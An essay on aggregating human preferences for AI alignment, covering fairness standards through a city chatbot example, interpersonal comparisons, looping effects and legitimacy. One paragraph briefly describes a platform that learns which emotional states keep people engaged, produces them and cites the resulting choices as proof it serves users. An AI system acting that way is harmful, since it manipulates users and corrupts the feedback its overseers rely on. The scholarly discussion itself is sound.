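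Some moral concerns never show up in comparisons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two goods and two recipients, who would benefit equally from either good. A rater wants each recipient to get something, but has no reason to favour either person when asked separately who should get each good. The rater objects only to a policy that gives both goods to the same person, and neither answer shows this objection. A basis could fit both answers perfectly and still omit this concern.

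### Preferences and values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks options without including the reasons. Two raters may choose the same answer, one for its honesty and the other for its brevity, then disagree about the next pair. Sometimes a person's values don't rank the options at all. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. A reward formula still gives both options a score, so it implies a preference or an exact tie where the person has neither.

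Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that ratings are information about what matters and shouldn't themselves be the target. For example, even if most users said they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, that wouldn't settle whether it should write them.

Gabriel adds three reasons to distrust choices. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences, some malicious, about how others live. They also adapt to their circumstances, so people with few opportunities learn to want little. Adaptation is a particular problem for a common basis. If a group is used to poor service and rates mediocre answers highly, a basis with no reconstruction error will reproduce its low expectations.

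One remedy is to use the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), imagines a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug. The man's informed preference is for the drug that works. Harsanyi also disregards "spurious" preferences, such as tastes that people pretend to have because they are fashionable. But he still defers to the person's own considered judgment. Sigmund Freud, for example, refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly, and on Harsanyi's view nobody else could overrule him.

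Informed preferences are hypothetical, however, so somebody has to work out what they are. A developer who tells users what they would want if they knew more has a lot of power over them. The best argument for relying on actual preferences is therefore that they are the least paternalistic evidence available, even though they may be poor evidence. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) cites experiments in which people who intervened in others' choices tended to follow their own preferences. Overruling raters may therefore just replace their tastes with the developer's.

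*Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* examines a related argument by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. He holds that satisfying preferences isn't the same as well-being, but that preferences can be evidence of well-being whichever theory of it is correct. They are good evidence when people are thinking of their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Most people can judge the tone of an answer this well, but fewer can judge its medical accuracy.

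The evidence is even weaker if the system has shaped the preferences it measures. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that a platform may learn which emotional states keep people engaged, produce those states, and then treat the resulting choices as proof that it serves its users well.

### Five standards applied to one case

Suppose that a city's chatbot writes a single version of each public notice, either with a table or in plain text. Of every 100 residents, 90 find tables slightly easier to read, and 10 use screen readers that garble them. These invented scores show how well each version serves a resident:

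| | Table | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Each of the 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Total for all 100 | 920 | 900 |

The chatbot's basis measures only length and humour, so it predicts that both versions suit everyone equally. Every decision rule that relies on these predictions gives a tie. Once the developer knows about the problem, five standards of fairness lead to different decisions. The last column shows a changed case in which plain text scores only 3 for every resident.

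| Standard | Plain text costs the 90 little | Plain text costs the 90 a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fidelity | No decision | No decision |
| Protection of the worst represented | Plain text | Plain text |
| Greatest total welfare | Table | Table |
| Influence in proportion to numbers | Table in 90% of notices | Table in 90% of notices |
| Acceptability to each person | Plain text | Table |

Equal fidelity requires the basis to describe both groups equally well. That means including a dimension for tables, or at least not using a basis that is accurate only for the majority. But a basis that describes both groups equally badly would also meet this standard, and the standard doesn't determine which version to publish. Its defenders can answer that the other standards can't protect the 10 until the developer knows what the 10 need.

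Protecting the worst represented can mean reducing the largest loss of accuracy, as fair PCA does, or helping the people a decision serves worst. The table of standards uses the second meaning. Under that meaning, the standard favours plain text, as max-min training does, even when the 10 gain only one point each and the 90 lose seven each.

Harsanyi argued for maximising total welfare. If each person's preferences and the system's satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system respects unanimous preferences, it must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. To justify equal weights, he imagined a person who is equally likely to be anyone. In the first version of the case, this person expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 from a table and 9 from plain text. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they are, behind a "veil of ignorance", but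 he assumed that they don't know the probabilities either and argued that they would protect the worst position. The thought experiment can therefore support either standard, depending on its assumptions.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that maximising average welfare can leave a group with almost nothing even though the system could have met its needs in full. Suppose a developer can question only one of two people, and questioning someone raises their welfare to 1. If not questioned, the first person has a welfare of 0.01 and the second has 0. The average is highest if the developer questions the second person, which leaves the first at 0.01. A defender of maximising the average can reply that questioning the first would leave the second with nothing. The theorem is therefore an objection to maximising the average only if the first person has a stronger claim for some other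 reason.

If influence is proportional to numbers, the 10 get their preferred version in a tenth of the notices. Proportional influence matters most when groups want opposite things. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) represents the preferences of a majority and a minority as two directions. When the angle between them was 90 degrees or less, all five rules in the experiment gave both groups at least their share. As the angle approached 180 degrees, averaging, the Borda count and a type of median reduced the minority's share towards zero.

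Fair representation requires a separate decision about how small a group can be and still deserve a share. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes a method that selects k positions to represent n people and guarantees representation to every cohesive group of at least n/k people. With five positions, a group needs at least 20 of the 100 residents for this guarantee. The group of 10 would be guaranteed representation only if the method selected at least ten positions.

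Proportionality could also be based on the strength of people's claims. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies this idea, which comes from the philosopher John Broome, to AI. If the strength of a claim is measured by how much the person stands to lose, the claims in the first version of the case add up to 70 for plain text and 90 for tables. One way to respect these claims would be to use plain text in 44% of notices instead of 10%.

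Acceptability to each person comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a principle is justified if nobody can reasonably reject it. On a simple reading, the developer compares the strongest individual objections without adding them up. One screen-reader user's loss of seven points outweighs any other resident's loss of one, however many others there are. In the second version, each of the 90 would lose seven points to give each of the 10 one, so the table wins. (Scanlon also gives some priority to people who are badly off, so real cases are less mechanical.)

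Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards of this kind, which they call contractualist. One objection is that people may never agree. They reply that a system can follow the rules people would agree to if they negotiated. Somebody then has to judge what those rules would be.

### Comparing strength of preference between people

The example assumes that a score of 9 means the same for every resident, which choices alone can't confirm. Doubling the scores of the 10 residents who prefer plain text, to 4 and 18, doesn't change their preference, but plain text now has the higher total, 990 to 940. Adding 10 points to their original scores instead, to give 12 and 19, means that the worst-served residents are among the other 90, and protecting them means publishing the table.

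According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, maximising total welfare requires comparable units of welfare, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss, while protecting the worst off requires comparable levels. Kenneth Arrow considered both kinds of comparison between people meaningless, which is part of the reason for his impossibility theorem. Allowing either kind makes it possible to satisfy the theorem's other conditions.

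A common workaround is to rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1. With only two versions of a notice, each resident then gains or loses one point, and maximising the total becomes a majority vote. Rescaling removes the fact that the 10 have much more at stake, even though it looks neutral. Inferring the strength of people's preferences from how consistently they rate is also unreliable, because a careful rater can look like a passionate one.

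Sceptics of such comparisons still make them in daily life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of comparing one person's discomfort in a mask with another's severe illness. Lionel Robbins, the economist who did most to discredit these comparisons, later clarified that he considered them useful and necessary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. He only wanted economists to recognise that they are value judgments. It is easier to compare something observable, such as whether a person can read the notice at all.

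### When a factor becomes a thing

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained the correlations between mental tests by a general factor of intelligence, g. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked this idea in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), accusing Spearman and his followers of reification, or mistaking an abstraction for a real thing. In his view, they had treated a mathematical axis as a property of the brain and ranked people by how much of it they had. Gould pointed out that rotating the axes can make g disappear without losing any information.

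The psychologist John B. Carroll (1995), in his commentary on *The Mismeasure of Man*, agrees that factors aren't physical things but denies that factor analysis treats them as such. He compares them to gravity, an abstraction that helps explain what people observe. Whether a factor is a cause is a question for other research to test. Psychometricians answer the argument about axes by pointing out that if the rotated factors are themselves correlated, a second factor analysis of those correlations produces a general factor again. This shows that the correlations don't depend on the choice of axes, but many small causes could still produce them.

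Carroll successfully defends the method, but Gould's warning still applies to careless use of it. Calling a dimension of preference "warmth" is harmless if the word only summarises choices, but it becomes a mistake if a company assumes that each user has a fixed desire for warmth and stops asking what they want. A general "quality" factor could also bring back the ranking of people, since raters who disagree with the majority would score low on it and a company might dismiss them as bad at their job.

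Labels can also change the people they describe. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the "looping effect" in *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006). His main example is multiple personality. When psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17. Doctors revised their description of the disorder to match, and patients came to expect more personalities. Hacking argues that the diagnosis created a new way to live and to understand oneself, and he doesn't claim that the patients were pretending. People can also resist a classification, as gay people did when they took control of theirs from doctors.

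A chatbot could produce a similar loop. If it classifies a user as someone who likes short answers, it will give mostly short ones. The user may get used to them or have no chance to choose anything else, and either way the new data will seem to confirm the label. A user who can see the label may also start to behave as it describes.

Hacking mentions a rival view, that treatments change people and ideas do not. The effects of labels and treatments are hard to separate in a chatbot, because the label determines the treatment. Developers could test which matters by hiding the label from some users and giving others a random mix of answers. Looping doesn't make a basis useless, since developers can measure preferences again. But if the weights stay the same for years, this may be partly because the system has kept them the same.

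### Which preferences should count

The collection *Preferences* begins with two philosophers' opposing views on whether a preference is by itself a reason to satisfy it. William James thought that any demand ought to be met unless another creature demands the opposite, so a developer who accepts his view needs a reason to exclude a preference. John Rawls held that even an intense desire is not by itself a reason in matters of justice, so on his view a preference needs further support before it counts.

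Preferences about other people's lives are the hardest to include. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a prude and a lewd man with one copy of a scandalous book. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and his second choice is to read it himself. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the lewd man reads the book and the prude does not, yet both would prefer that the prude read it instead. Respecting even a unanimous preference can therefore conflict with personal freedom. One solution is to exclude such "meddlesome" preferences. For example, a developer could ignore a rater's wish that other users get no help with a lawful private matter.

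Preferences for other people's welfare also pose a problem. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that including them counts some people's welfare more than once. If ten relatives want a child to be happy, the child's happiness counts eleven times, while the happiness of an orphan whom nobody else cares about counts once.

Judgments of harm raise the opposite problem, because the best-informed people may be a minority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice certain antisemitic tropes, a system that averages their ratings will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, who also tend to be better informed. Critics can object that whoever decides which raters are affected, or which preferences are malicious, could use that power to silence unpopular opinions. The developer would at least have to publish the reasons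 for each exclusion and let the excluded people challenge them.

### Who may decide, and for how many models

Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory would have no right to build it into AI for everybody, because reasonable people would still disagree and imposing the theory on them would be a form of domination. He suggests three fairer ways to choose principles: looking for those that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance; and holding votes and public debates.

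Human rights and voting both have gaps as ways to choose a system's values. Rights against violence have wide support but rarely settle how a chatbot should answer, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Before a vote, someone must decide who may vote. Apparent agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreement about what they mean. Few of the documents came from Africa or South America.

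Agreeing on principles doesn't end the dispute. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites research in which the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer in a substantial share of preference data. In those cases, the people or models that interpret the principles decide which answer is better. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, argue that even the popular aim of a "helpful, honest and harmless" AI is incomplete. They would base alignment on principles from a fair process that developers can justify to the people affected.

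Having many models would reduce the number of shared decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each system to follow the standards of its role, with limits on harm to outsiders. They also argue that no company has an incentive to build a single AI that serves all of humanity impartially, and that such a system would concentrate enormous power.

A shared model has advantages too. The public can inspect one set of rules more easily than thousands, and a small group doesn't have to pay for or train its own system. Using separate models also doesn't settle disputes about their effects on one another. Gabriel doubts that societies can fully separate their AI systems, and compares AI systems to the internet, where common protocols still matter despite local controls. The city could publish each notice in two versions, but it couldn't give each group of residents its own rules about when the chatbot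 may reveal a neighbour's address.

### Agreement as evidence of what is right

A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet gives a reason to treat agreement among raters around the world that an answer is wrong as evidence that it is. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each person has only a 40% chance. And if all 101 repeat what they learned from the same source, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

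Moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, need a reason to think that raters are better than chance at detecting them. Gabriel notes that many past societies accepted serious injustices, which is a reason for doubt. He also quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene's description of morality as a set of adaptations that help selfish individuals cooperate. If Greene is right, people may agree because the same beliefs helped their ancestors survive, whether or not those beliefs are true. A realist can reply that some beliefs could both help people cooperate and be true, and that beliefs which survive criticism from many cultures deserve more trust.

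People who reject moral facts can still value agreement, though they can't treat it as evidence of such facts. Gabriel points out that shared principles help communities cooperate, and that a fair vote can make a decision legitimate, so that even people who voted against it have reason to accept it. Legitimacy doesn't make the decision correct, and it extends only to the people who took part. Animals and future generations can't rate answers, so a basis that fitted every rater perfectly could still leave out their interests.
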